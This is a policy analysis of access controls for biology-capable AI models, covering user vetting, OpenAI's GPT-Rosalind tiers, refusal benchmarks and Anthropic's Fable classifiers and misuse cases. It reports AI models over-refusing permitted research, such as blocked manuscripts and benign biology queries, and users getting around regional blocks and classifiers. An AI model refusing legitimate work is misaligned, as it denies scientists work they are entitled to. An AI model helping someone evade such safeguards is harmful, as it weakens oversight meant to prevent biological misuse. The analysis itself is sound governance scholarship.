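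The host would then screen outputs and monitor behaviour. Suppose a researcher who has declared a project on influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the project, and the work continues. If someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes produced the same sequences, the reviewer would investigate. The host would also look for patterns over time, such as repeated flagged outputs. A person would have to review the case before the host suspended anyone.

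Hosts would punish misuse by withdrawing access. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share a list of the people and institutions they had excluded for misuse, so that those excluded could not move to another service.

Feldman and colleagues justify their proposal by the weakness of content screening, but they rely on the same screening to find suspicious users. If a dangerous design is too new for the software to recognise, no reviewer will see it and it won't count towards a suspicious pattern. Monitoring can still pick up other signs, such as unusual times or rates of use. But an insider who works slowly and stays close to a declared project would be hard to catch, and Feldman and colleagues admit that no system of access control fully solves this. They also accept that a government could set up a front institution. The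 1995 plague order shows that a single person may be able to invent an institution if nobody checks, so hosts would have to verify institutions as carefully as institutions verify people.

Punishing whole institutions gives universities a strong reason to vet carefully, but it could also make them reluctant to vouch for anyone whose work is unusual. This is because a university bears the risk if the researcher misuses the model, but loses little by refusing, since a refusal mostly hurts the researcher. Some institutions gave up regulated work with select agents to avoid the burden, which suggests that vetting would cause more friction than Feldman and colleagues expect. They expect little because scientists already need approval for laboratory work and grants.

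### How far the banking analogy goes

This proposal is modeled on the know-your-customer duty that banks have as part of the controls against money laundering. Banks must also refuse customers on sanctions lists and report suspicious transactions. Feldman and colleagues call this approach proven. Their main evidence is that payment systems still process huge numbers of transactions, which shows that customers can tolerate the checks. But transaction volume is little evidence of how much laundering the checks prevent, and Feldman and colleagues do not estimate that amount.

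The analogy is also weak. Banks are legally required to carry out the checks, but the proposed scheme would be voluntary at first, so a strict host could lose customers to a lax one. A shared exclusion list would help only if most hosts joined. Money launderers also usually need to keep using the financial system, which gives banks repeated chances to notice them. Someone misusing a design tool might need it only briefly, or might avoid the hosts by downloading an open-weight model. Feldman and colleagues say their framework can't control models that people run on their own computers.

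Banks also have many past crimes to learn from, whereas hosts of biological models have hardly any confirmed cases of misuse and would have to guess which behaviour should raise an alarm. Perhaps the most important difference is the harm done when a check misses someone. Tracing a launderer months later can still lead to a conviction and recover some of the money, but tracing the designer of a pathogen after an outbreak would not undo the outbreak. The banking comparison is therefore better evidence that identity checks deter people and help investigators than that they stop a determined attacker.

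### Licences for users of AI scientists

Institutional vouching establishes who someone is, but it doesn't show they can use a research agent safely. *Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes that users obtain a licence, much as drivers do. Applicants would take a training course and pass a test on responsible use. The system would record every session under the user's licence number, auditors would review the logs regularly, and irresponsible users could lose their licences. *Nature Communications* published a later version, *Risks of AI scientists*, in 2025.

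Tang and colleagues also suggest that researchers submit each project to a committee before using an agent, as they already do for studies on human patients. Alternatively, human experts could approve every request the agent makes to a critical tool. This might have been practical for the agents of early 2024, but it would be very slow for current ones, which can make many requests in a single run. A committee could instead approve a project with fixed limits on which tools the agent may use.

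The licence proposal leaves out who would issue the licence, what the test would cover and which systems would count as scientific agents. Because a test measures knowledge, a malicious expert would probably pass it. The licence makes more sense as protection against accidents. Tang and colleagues also worry about accidents, such as an agent creating a hazardous by-product while carrying out a harmless request. A trained user is more likely to notice the danger and stop the run.

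Other recent proposals also focus on safe use. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman, recommends requiring a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before anyone gets managed access to a high-risk model. They expect AI to bring more people into advanced biology, including some who have good intentions but little safety training. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) puts more of the duty on the institution that deploys the agent, which should document why the system is safe, restrict what it can do, keep complete records and be able to shut it down immediately. The institution should also allow more autonomy only after the agent has proved reliable with less, since an agent that reads papers well may still be unfit to run a chemistry laboratory. A licence for the user can't replace these controls, because even a careful user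 may not be able to follow everything the agent does.

### An invented example of false rejections

Very few applicants are malicious, which creates a statistical problem for vetting that better training won't fix. Suppose 50,000 people apply to use a model and five of them intend to cause harm. Suppose also that vetting catches 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest. These numbers are invented, and the 90% is probably too high given how easily an insider can pass.

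On average, the vetting stops 4.5 of the five malicious applicants. It also rejects 2% of the other 49,995, or about 1,000 legitimate people. The malicious share of everyone refused is therefore:

4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 999.9) ≈ 0.45%

Fewer than 1 in 200 of the people refused are malicious. That proportion would barely change even if the vetting caught all five, because the 1,000 mistaken refusals would remain. Reducing the error rate for legitimate applicants from 2% to 0.2% would help much more. It would cut mistaken refusals to about 100, and roughly 1 in 23 of the people refused would then be malicious.

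The vetting is still useful in this example, since it cuts the expected number of malicious users from 5 to 0.5. Whether that justifies 1,000 refusals depends on how much harm one user could do and whether the people refused can get a similar model elsewhere. If the vetting catches or misses each of the five independently, the chance that at least one gets through is about 41%. The host therefore can't rely on vetting alone if one user could cause a catastrophe.

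The Select Agent Program refuses far fewer people. At its 2024 rate, it would refuse about 210 of 50,000 applicants. Most of its criteria are matters of record, such as a conviction, so officials make fewer difficult judgements. A host that assessed people's intentions or the quality of their reasons would probably make more mistakes.

Because most of the people refused are innocent, a refusal by one host should not count against someone elsewhere. The shared list in Feldman and colleagues' *Know your scientist* is meant for people who have misused a model, which is a sensible limit if hosts respect it. But the paper leaves appeals to each host. A mistaken entry would shut a researcher out of every participating service, so the list needs a common way to correct errors.

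### Researchers without an institution

Institutional vetting is hardest on people who have no suitable institution. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for someone who has no affiliation and does no advanced biological research to have independent access to tools that could help design a pandemic pathogen. This position is fair for the most dangerous models, but some independent researchers do serious work. A legitimate start-up may have no biosafety committee, federal grants or compliance history to show a host. A small laboratory may have a biosafety committee but nobody with time to process requests.

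The proposed remedy is sponsorship, in which a recognised institution could apply on behalf of an independent researcher, visiting scholar or collaborator. The institution would vet the person and the project, take responsibility for oversight and risk its own standing if something went wrong. This could work well for someone who has colleagues at a university. It is less promising for a start-up that competes with the possible sponsor, or for a researcher in a country where few institutions are on the host's list.

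The select agent experience gives another reason for doubt. Berger and colleagues found that institutions saved money on vetting partly by cutting their visiting scientist programmes, so outsiders may be among the first to lose access when vetting is expensive. Their interviewees suggested that researchers whose own institutions had given up the work could continue it at another facility, but Berger and colleagues say this is feasible only if visiting becomes easier. Paying sponsors for their time could help, as could holding them liable only when they had been careless, although limiting liability would weaken the accountability that Feldman and colleagues want.

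Feldman and colleagues also suggest that an institution's refusal to sponsor someone is a sign of risk. A refusal is weak evidence of risk, since an institution might refuse because it lacks staff, doesn't know the applicant or sees no benefit to itself. Counting it against applicants would penalise the people sponsorship is supposed to help.

A personal licence or biosafety certificate might be fairer to independent researchers, who could earn one without finding a sponsor and keep it when changing jobs. Holders would still need an identity check, and for the riskiest models a host could reasonably insist on a supervised laboratory as well. For less dangerous models, the host may learn nearly as much from a certificate, a verified identity and a record of use as from a letter by a university that barely knows the applicant.

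## OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and its two access tiers

GPT-Rosalind is OpenAI's family of models for life sciences research. OpenAI approves organisations, and each organisation then decides which of its staff may use the models, much as *Know your scientist* proposes. OpenAI keeps the weights, and scientists use the models through ChatGPT, an API or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to review literature, analyse genetic data and plan experiments. Nearly 2,000 GPT-Rosalind agents took 32 minutes to process the results of disrupting 1,947 genes in mouse brains, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). The explanations the agents proposed still need laboratory tests.

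### How access widened

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate models for risks of severe harm. It added stronger safeguards and acknowledged that its standard safeguards could cause "high friction for some researchers". To reduce that friction, it offered the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to select institutions that already had service agreements with it. Approved institutions got more detailed answers on dual-use topics, while OpenAI continued to block help with weapons. Institutions applied through their account representative, so a laboratory that wasn't already a customer had no obvious way to apply.

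That programme loosened the safeguards on existing models, whereas GPT-Rosalind is a separate model. OpenAI launched it on 16 April 2026 for qualified enterprise customers in the United States. Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute were among the first (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). In June OpenAI released a version based on GPT-5.5 and opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide. It also began offering a managed workspace to organisations without an enterprise account (OpenAI, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*). The preview ended on 11 September, but organisations still needed OpenAI's approval to use the model. On 30 October OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), and a limited set of organisations can now use GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

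### Discovery and Research

OpenAI now divides access into two tiers, which OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes as follows.

| | Discovery | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Everyday science, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments | Frontier biological work |
| Models | The existing Rosalind 5.5 model, with safeguards specific to this tier | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and GPT-6 Rosalind Research |
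| Monitoring | Stricter | Less strict |
| Moving between tiers | Approval does not include Research | Discovery customers need a further review |

The tier with the more capable models has the lighter monitoring. This makes some sense if the extra review works, because scientists at the frontier ask many questions that look alarming out of context, and strict monitoring would keep interrupting them. NTI's framework does the reverse, lowering the checks on users whom a host can monitor. But relying more on review and less on monitoring is a poor way to catch insiders, because a malicious scientist at a well-run institute would pass the review and then face less monitoring than a Discovery user.

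### From application to activation

A biotechnology company, for example, applies for access through an employee with authority to represent it. The employee signs in, selects the organisation, completes its verification, describes the research and intended use, reviews the options for handling data, and submits the application. During the preview, the person who submitted the form also had to pass a government ID check and supply basic business information.

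If OpenAI approves a company, a verified owner or administrator of the company's account must accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorise activation. Staff can't use the model until activation is complete, even if the company has passed verification and signed everything.

The company then has to choose its users. In an enterprise workspace, the owner puts the approved scientists in a group, creates a role for them, and turns GPT-Rosalind on for that role and off for ordinary members. A person has access if any of their roles allows it, so the owner has to check all of them when a scientist moves to a different project. Otherwise, the scientist could keep access through a forgotten role. GPT-6 Rosalind Research is off for its first two weeks unless an administrator enables it.

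Approval covers internal work by authorised staff. An approved company may not share its credentials or give outsiders access through a product, an API, an agent or a service. Without this ban, it could resell the model to people OpenAI had not vetted. The ban also stops software firms from building commercial tools for biologists on GPT-Rosalind, even if they vet their customers carefully.

### Who qualifies

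OpenAI judges applicants on three principles, which OpenAI's *Request access* sets out in most detail:

- **Beneficial use.** The organisation does legitimate scientific research with clear public benefit, such as advancing biomedical science or strengthening biodefence.
- **Governance and safety oversight.** It has ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person who is accountable for safety.
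- **Controlled access.** It gives access only to people with an approved need, removes it promptly when the need ends and protects its accounts from intruders.

Two of the three principles concern how an organisation is run, and large companies have compliance and security departments that can answer questions about this. A start-up with four employees could name one as the accountable person but would struggle to show that staff can report that person's misconduct to someone else. A scientist who works alone has no organisation to put forward, and in practice neither do many academics who pay for their own accounts. Approval of one university laboratory doesn't extend to the rest of the university, so a colleague in another laboratory may need to apply separately.

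The first principle requires OpenAI to judge whether research has a "clear public benefit", which is hard to predict for basic science. Officials in the Select Agent Program, by contrast, mostly look for convictions and other matters of record. Applicants who want to question OpenAI's decision follow the instructions in their notice or contact customer support. IBBIS, which has a much smaller collection of restricted data, goes further by giving rejected applicants its reasons and letting them dispute the decision.

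### Other routes to access

OpenAI announced the Rosalind Academic Plan on 15 October 2026 in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The plan gives eligible laboratories at US universities sponsored access. The head of the laboratory or a designated lead applies and controls who may use the model. The plan doesn't include API access, and the privacy and security arrangements for enterprise customers don't automatically apply, which could matter to a laboratory that holds patient data. Universities outside the United States still need a business or enterprise agreement.

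OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is a separate offer that is easy to confuse with this plan. It gives individual faculty members and postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years up to three free subscriptions to ordinary ChatGPT for up to 12 months. It does not include GPT-Rosalind, so joining may not help someone whose biology questions ChatGPT blocks.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out a separate scheme for organisations that want to do biology with the mainline models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and the research must fit their institution's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The organisation promises to have channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours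 if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse.

These terms are demanding for a scheme that doesn't include the specialised model. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the terms, the customer must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. A pharmaceutical company can probably absorb that risk, but a university's lawyers might decide that one laboratory's convenience doesn't justify the risk, just as some institutions gave up select agents.

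OpenAI offers its most generous terms for defensive work. Under Rosalind Biodefense, it pays for access and provides help for trusted developers building tools for purposes such as early outbreak detection. One of the first was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders by what the sequences do, so it can catch dangerous designs that don't resemble anything known. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* invites applications from academic, non-profit and commercial teams worldwide. OpenAI has also extended access to CEPI and to selected US government and allied partners, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. These choices fit the argument that access should go first to people who reduce risk, although OpenAI alone decides who qualifies.

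### How OpenAI watches for misuse

Vetting users matters more for GPT-Rosalind than for OpenAI's other models because GPT-Rosalind's answers are less restricted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the June version, the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. It also chose not to use the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its flagship models. OpenAI still trained GPT-Rosalind to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. This training protects against users who state a harmful purpose or make it obvious, but it can do little about those who hide it well. The Discovery tier now has its own safeguards.

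After granting access, OpenAI looks for signs of misuse using safety classifiers, indicators for each account and organisation, information from customers and, where available, specialist review. Reviewers consider whether the activity fits the approved purpose. A change in the kind of work or in the group of users can also prompt questions. OpenAI can then ask for an explanation, narrow the customer's access or revoke it.

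The weakness of this arrangement is that the user already has the answer by the time anyone reviews it. But a person who wants to misuse a biological design still has to make it, which may give reviewers days or weeks to prevent harm. Whether they use that time depends on what they can see. OpenAI says its review process varies with the customer's set-up and the information available to it, so customers whose data it doesn't retain would presumably be harder to monitor. Reviewers also can't read everything that 2,000 agents produce in half an hour, so for large jobs the classifiers have to find the few passages worth a person's attention.

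### What the gated model adds

GPT-Rosalind is slightly better at biology than the general model it was built from. The table gives OpenAI's June results on three tests that the company designed itself. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and using fewer makes the work faster and cheaper.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench (chemistry of drugs) | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7.2% |
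| GeneBench (long genetic analyses) | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% |
| LabWorkBench (laboratory protocols) | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5.3% |

The largest gain in accuracy is 7.4 percentage points, in laboratory work. On its product page, *Rosalind*, OpenAI advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token" on GeneBench. Most of that increase comes from using fewer tokens. Accuracy rose by about 6% in relative terms while token use fell by 31%, which together give roughly the advertised figure. The first GPT-Rosalind also had a mixed record, beating the general GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a public test of research skills.

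OpenAI also ran tests closer to misuse. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one, a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power per answer, did better than GPT-Rosalind in some areas. On a DNA design task, GPT-Rosalind fell well short of the threshold OpenAI had set for significant ability, which was beating a simple, freely available program 80% of the time. OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical risk but below "Critical", the top level.

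General models have the same rating. OpenAI gave it to the three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes it for those two newer models. General models are also catching up on specialised skills. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by GPT-6 models bind to their intended targets, five in all.

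The June evidence suggests that approved users mainly gain a model that will answer more of their questions, and that its extra knowledge is secondary. For people without approval, the obvious substitute is OpenAI's general model, though its usefulness depends on which questions it refuses.

### What the general models refuse

SecureBio built a benchmark to measure this. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) divides biology prompts into three sets. The first has 249 prompts on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, which models should refuse for all general users. The second has 149 prompts on dual-use research that verified scientists need but the public does not. The third has 144 harmless prompts, many of them close to a dangerous subject, which models should always answer. A model that treats all users alike can't handle the dual-use set correctly, because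 it will either refuse the scientists or answer everyone else too.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts and had to agree on each one after three rounds of review. Marshall and colleagues gave every prompt to 52 models ten times. If the developer's own filter didn't block a request, three smaller models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. A partial or mistaken answer still counted as an answer. The scores therefore measure how readily a model answers, and a permissive model with poor knowledge may give little help.

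Refusal rates on the two restricted sets ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Claude model also answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% of the restricted prompts in May 2026 but only 52.3% when Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on 2 July with the same prompts and grading. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 45.5% to 73.5% over the same period and answered almost as many harmless prompts as before. A host can evidently tighten or loosen a model's safeguards within weeks without renaming the model, so a single test result doesn't stay reliable for long.

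SecureBio also tested GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI released it to a limited set of organisations in June. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts. This gap matters more for Sol than for a weaker model because Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. But BioTIER's refusal score normally pools catastrophic topics with dual-use ones, so Sol doesn't necessarily answer a third of the most dangerous questions.

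A refusal by OpenAI also has less effect if another model will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts, so anyone who would settle for a weaker model's answers could get them for most of these prompts without OpenAI's approval.

### Complaints from researchers

Individual researchers describe the general models as much more obstructive than a 99% score suggests. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, one long-standing subscriber recalls that Codex, left to work overnight before a deadline, stopped with a warning that eligible researchers could apply for trusted access. The subscriber, who uses the tools for genomics and teaching, worries that such restrictions will widen the gap for scientists in countries such as Brazil, where equipment and software are already harder to get.

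A virologist in Taiwan reports that OpenAI blocked a question about acidity inside infected cells. The virologist's university has no institutional account, so the virologist pays for a personal one and can't apply. Someone working on diabetes complains that "Astra" (GPT-6.2 Astra or a related model) pauses for extra checks at every turn and sometimes blocks benign requests. Another user couldn't get a finished manuscript proofread.

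These unverified reports come from people who chose to complain, so they can't show how common the problem is. They also don't necessarily contradict SecureBio's result, because BioTIER tests models on single questions, without tools, while a research agent may take dozens of steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly stopped, a harmless 50-step job would have about a 39% chance of being interrupted. Real errors probably cluster in certain subjects, so a virologist might encounter them every day while some other scientists would hardly notice them.

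One contributor, a doctoral student in immunology in the United States, proposes a yearly check for individuals that combines a background check, a questionnaire, evidence of working in the field and an automatic search for publications. This resembles the personal licence that Tang and colleagues suggested, but without the training. OpenAI already checks the identity of people who apply on behalf of an organisation and could easily extend this to individuals. Replacing the employer would be harder, because OpenAI currently relies on employers to supervise users, remove access when a project ends and report misuse within a day.

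## Anthropic's biology restrictions and verification programme

Anthropic offers one model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, but safety classifiers stop it from answering many biology questions. Mythos has looser biology safeguards and is for organisations that Anthropic has vetted. OpenAI instead gave GPT-Rosalind its own training for biology and lets only approved users access it.

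Fable and Mythos share a model, so programmers, lawyers and office workers can use nearly everything Anthropic's best system can do. But protection against biological misuse depends heavily on Fable's classifiers, because every Fable user is already sending requests to the Mythos model. If people could reliably get past those classifiers, vetting applicants for Mythos would achieve little.

The restrictions hardly affect Fable's average performance in science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of agents doing scientific research, Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scores 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards activated. But an average can hide a single field in which most requests fail, and biologists complain that this is happening in theirs.

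Approved users may not gain much raw ability over Opus 5.5, Anthropic's next model down. On one protein design test, Mythos 5.2 scores 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scores 82.6%. As with GPT-Rosalind, the main benefit of approval is probably that the model answers more questions.

### How a request falls back to a weaker model

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic writes a set of rules, called a constitution, about which biology topics to restrict, and trains the classifier on examples based on them. The rules aim to separate clearly harmful and dual-use requests from harmless ones, and the classifier blocks the first two kinds. It also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to the boundary, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. A student's question about how a common virus enters cells might fall inside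 this margin.

The margin exists because classifiers make mistakes. Some dangerous requests look safer than they are, and the margin catches some of these by also blocking requests that look safe. A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more honest people.

Fable users whose requests are blocked usually still get an answer. The system sends the request to an Opus model, currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry, and tells the user it has switched. A wrongly blocked request therefore tends to get a weaker answer instead of none, although Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse.

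The fallback is more disruptive for agents. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. An agent reviewing the literature could trigger a block because of a paper it found, even if the scientist's question was harmless. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Software that uses the API gets no fallback unless its developer has set one up, so the request stops. A scientist who leaves an agent working overnight could find that it halted early, or that a weaker model did most of the work.

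Anthropic also charges for biology requests that it blocks before Fable has written anything, and it charges separately for the reply from Opus. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks at the same stage. Anthropic justifies the charge by saying that it makes coordinated attacks on the safeguards harder, and that false positives are rarest in biology and the other categories where it applies. It doesn't publish its false-positive rates, so a researcher who pays for a mistaken block can't check the second claim.

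### The June launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together in June 2026. The health industry outlet HLTH (2026) reported that Anthropic would redirect "certain sensitive queries" to Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time. The restriction was broader than this suggested, as Anthropic wrote in August that it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked".

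Anthropic had promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery and scientific research, and AI researchers quickly objected when they learned that it would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Their complaint was fair, since Anthropic itself wrote two months after the launch that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

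Anthropic justifies the block partly by citing its assessments, which found that Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant uplift, including abilities that person couldn't find anywhere else. Harmful and beneficial requests are also hard to tell apart, so people can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against.

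Anthropic says that building a precise classifier before launch would have delayed Fable for everyone by weeks or months. On this argument, biologists lost nothing at first, because otherwise nobody would have had the model. The argument is persuasive for the first few weeks but weakens with time, because a delayed launch would eventually have happened, and professional biologists were still falling back to Opus in August. Anthropic also earned money from launching early, but a company that cared only about revenue would presumably have served the biologists too.

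*Know your scientist* argues against content screening, and its argument applies to Fable too. If that argument is right, a stricter classifier mostly adds false positives, and honest specialists are affected most because their ordinary questions sound the most alarming. Anthropic's models were already cautious before Fable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused many harmless prompts in SecureBio's test.

### What the August update changed

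On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that, in its own testing, a retrained classifier had reduced biology fallbacks across its products by about 85%. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and produced new training data. Fable could now help more people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could support health professionals on more clinical tasks.

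Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5, so a toxicologist could often still get an answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes this dual-use work as still barred, which is true only of Fable. The answer from Opus 5 would also be better than one given in June, when the fallback was Opus 4.8, but malicious users benefit from that improvement too.

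The 85% figure is an average over all users, so it doesn't show how much any particular group gained. Suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 biology requests in a day, 900 everyday questions about health or coursework and 100 from professional researchers. If the new classifier lets through 850 of the everyday questions and none of the professional ones, fallbacks drop by 85% and the researchers are no better off. The real split is unknown, but the list of topics that stayed blocked suggests specialists gained much less than the public.

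The figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get through. Suppose ten of those 1,000 requests were dangerous. The 150 that the new classifier still blocks might include all ten or only five, and the reduction would be 85% either way. The false negative rate, the share of dangerous requests that the classifier misses, would distinguish the two cases. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no number.

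Anthropic could reduce false positives by training a classifier that better distinguishes harmless requests from dangerous ones, which needn't let more dangerous requests through. It could also narrow the safety margin, which probably does let more through unless the classifier has also improved. Anthropic describes doing both. An outside group could separate the effects by running the same harmless and dangerous prompts before and after an update, as SecureBio has done for other models. Detailed results might help people find gaps in the classifier, but a single overall miss rate would give them little help.

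Later in August, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered scientists 10,000 places on a year-long plan, with standard seats free and seats with five times the usage limit at $15 a month. Researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to Opus-class models, a restriction unrelated to price.

### The scientists Anthropic cut off

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In all five, the researchers were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models and had got around its regional blocks. Anthropic banned the accounts and withheld the names of the institutions and countries. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos, so the cases are evidence about the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable models.

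| Research | What the classifier did | What else concerned Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter the chikungunya virus | Blocked the requests | A military institute was due to do the work |
| Planned experiments on bird flu in mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models, so the researcher used older, weaker ones | The researcher hid their identity and location |
| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Let Opus 5 draft the whole application in about an hour | The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers |
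| Catalogue and design of venom molecules, mainly for painkillers | Mostly let it through | The same methods could produce paralysing agents |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Mostly let it through | The researcher told Claude to keep progress reports vague about which agents were involved |

The classifier kept novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, as Anthropic intended. It limited the bird flu researcher to models that, by Anthropic's estimate, could offer mostly clerical help. It allowed the venom and toxin work because that work concerned new compounds that might become medicines. It allowed the orthopoxvirus application because the aim was to weaken a virus, although what the work would reveal about immune evasion could also help someone trying to preserve or strengthen that ability. That customer was using Opus 5, which now answers many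 of the biology questions Fable blocks. This fallback reduces the help a malicious person gets, but it may not reduce it to a safe level.

Anthropic describes these people as working scientists and doesn't claim to know whether any of them meant harm. Its suspicion came mostly from the context: the institution, the hidden identities and the vague reports. Hiding one's location is a weak sign of bad intent, because even a scientist with a harmless project has to do it to use Claude from a blocked country. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

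Anthropic said it banned the venom and toxin accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions. It could establish this without deciding whether anyone was building a weapon. The same approach wouldn't work for a researcher with a similar project in Boston or London, who breaks no regional rule and may have an excellent reputation.

Even a completely honest user might be contributing to a weapon without knowing it. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher could pass an interview and truthfully describe the project as they understood it.

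Press accounts were less careful about intent than Anthropic was. Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, begins with "several potential plots" but later explains the uncertainty. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised". McPhillips stays closer to the evidence in CNN's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, writing that the accounts used Claude in ways that "could support" weapons development.

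Volz also quotes two outside experts who had read Anthropic's report before its release. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, called the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers", which is more than Anthropic had established. He wants to limit models this capable to trusted researchers because he believes Russia, China and North Korea are still developing biological weapons. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the CDC in 2025, said the cases supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to build pathogens. Volz doesn't quote any virologists who might have defended the work as routine, so readers can't tell how unusual it was.

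Anthropic defends the bans by arguing that missing a weapons programme could be catastrophic, while a scientist banned by mistake loses an account. This is reasonable for a single case, but harder to defend as a general policy if most of the people affected are doing civilian science. They have little chance to clear their names when the company won't say who they are or what they did. Anthropic didn't name them because doing so could expose innocent people to harm.

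The bans didn't work for long, either. The chikungunya request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and the platform's operator regained access within days. The operator had also set up a competitor's more permissive model to answer the requests that Claude refused. These users evidently considered another model good enough for some of their work, though Anthropic's claim that Fable offers help unavailable elsewhere may be true of the hardest tasks.

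Anthropic concludes that in technical dual-use fields a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it can't reliably identify the user's intent. Anthropic wants to combine filters for the most dangerous content with trusted access for verified users. This conclusion suits Anthropic, which was launching such a programme the same month. But *Know your scientist* had argued for verifying users seven months earlier without a product to promote, and the venom and toxin cases illustrate the problem well.

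### The Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program in September 2026, following a smaller access programme set up with the US government. According to Anthropic, the smaller programme's first participants had enrolled by late August. The new programme gives approved life scientists Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". Including the smaller models is sensible because a laboratory that only wants fewer interruptions doesn't have to apply for the most dangerous model.

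According to press reports, a standard authorisation covers a team and must be renewed every year, while a high-risk authorisation covers a single project and must be renewed every six months. If these reports are right, the standard authorisation resembles OpenAI's approval of organisations, and the high-risk one resembles the project check that Carter and Butchello recommend for the riskiest tools. Approving each project separately means more paperwork. A three-year high-risk project would need an initial approval and five renewals, and a late decision could interrupt experiments already under way.

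The same reports say that approval removes the blocks on life-science requests. Anthropic itself promises only looser safeguards, so the model may still refuse some requests from approved scientists. In its September misuse report, Anthropic also calls for filters on the highest-risk content alongside trusted access.

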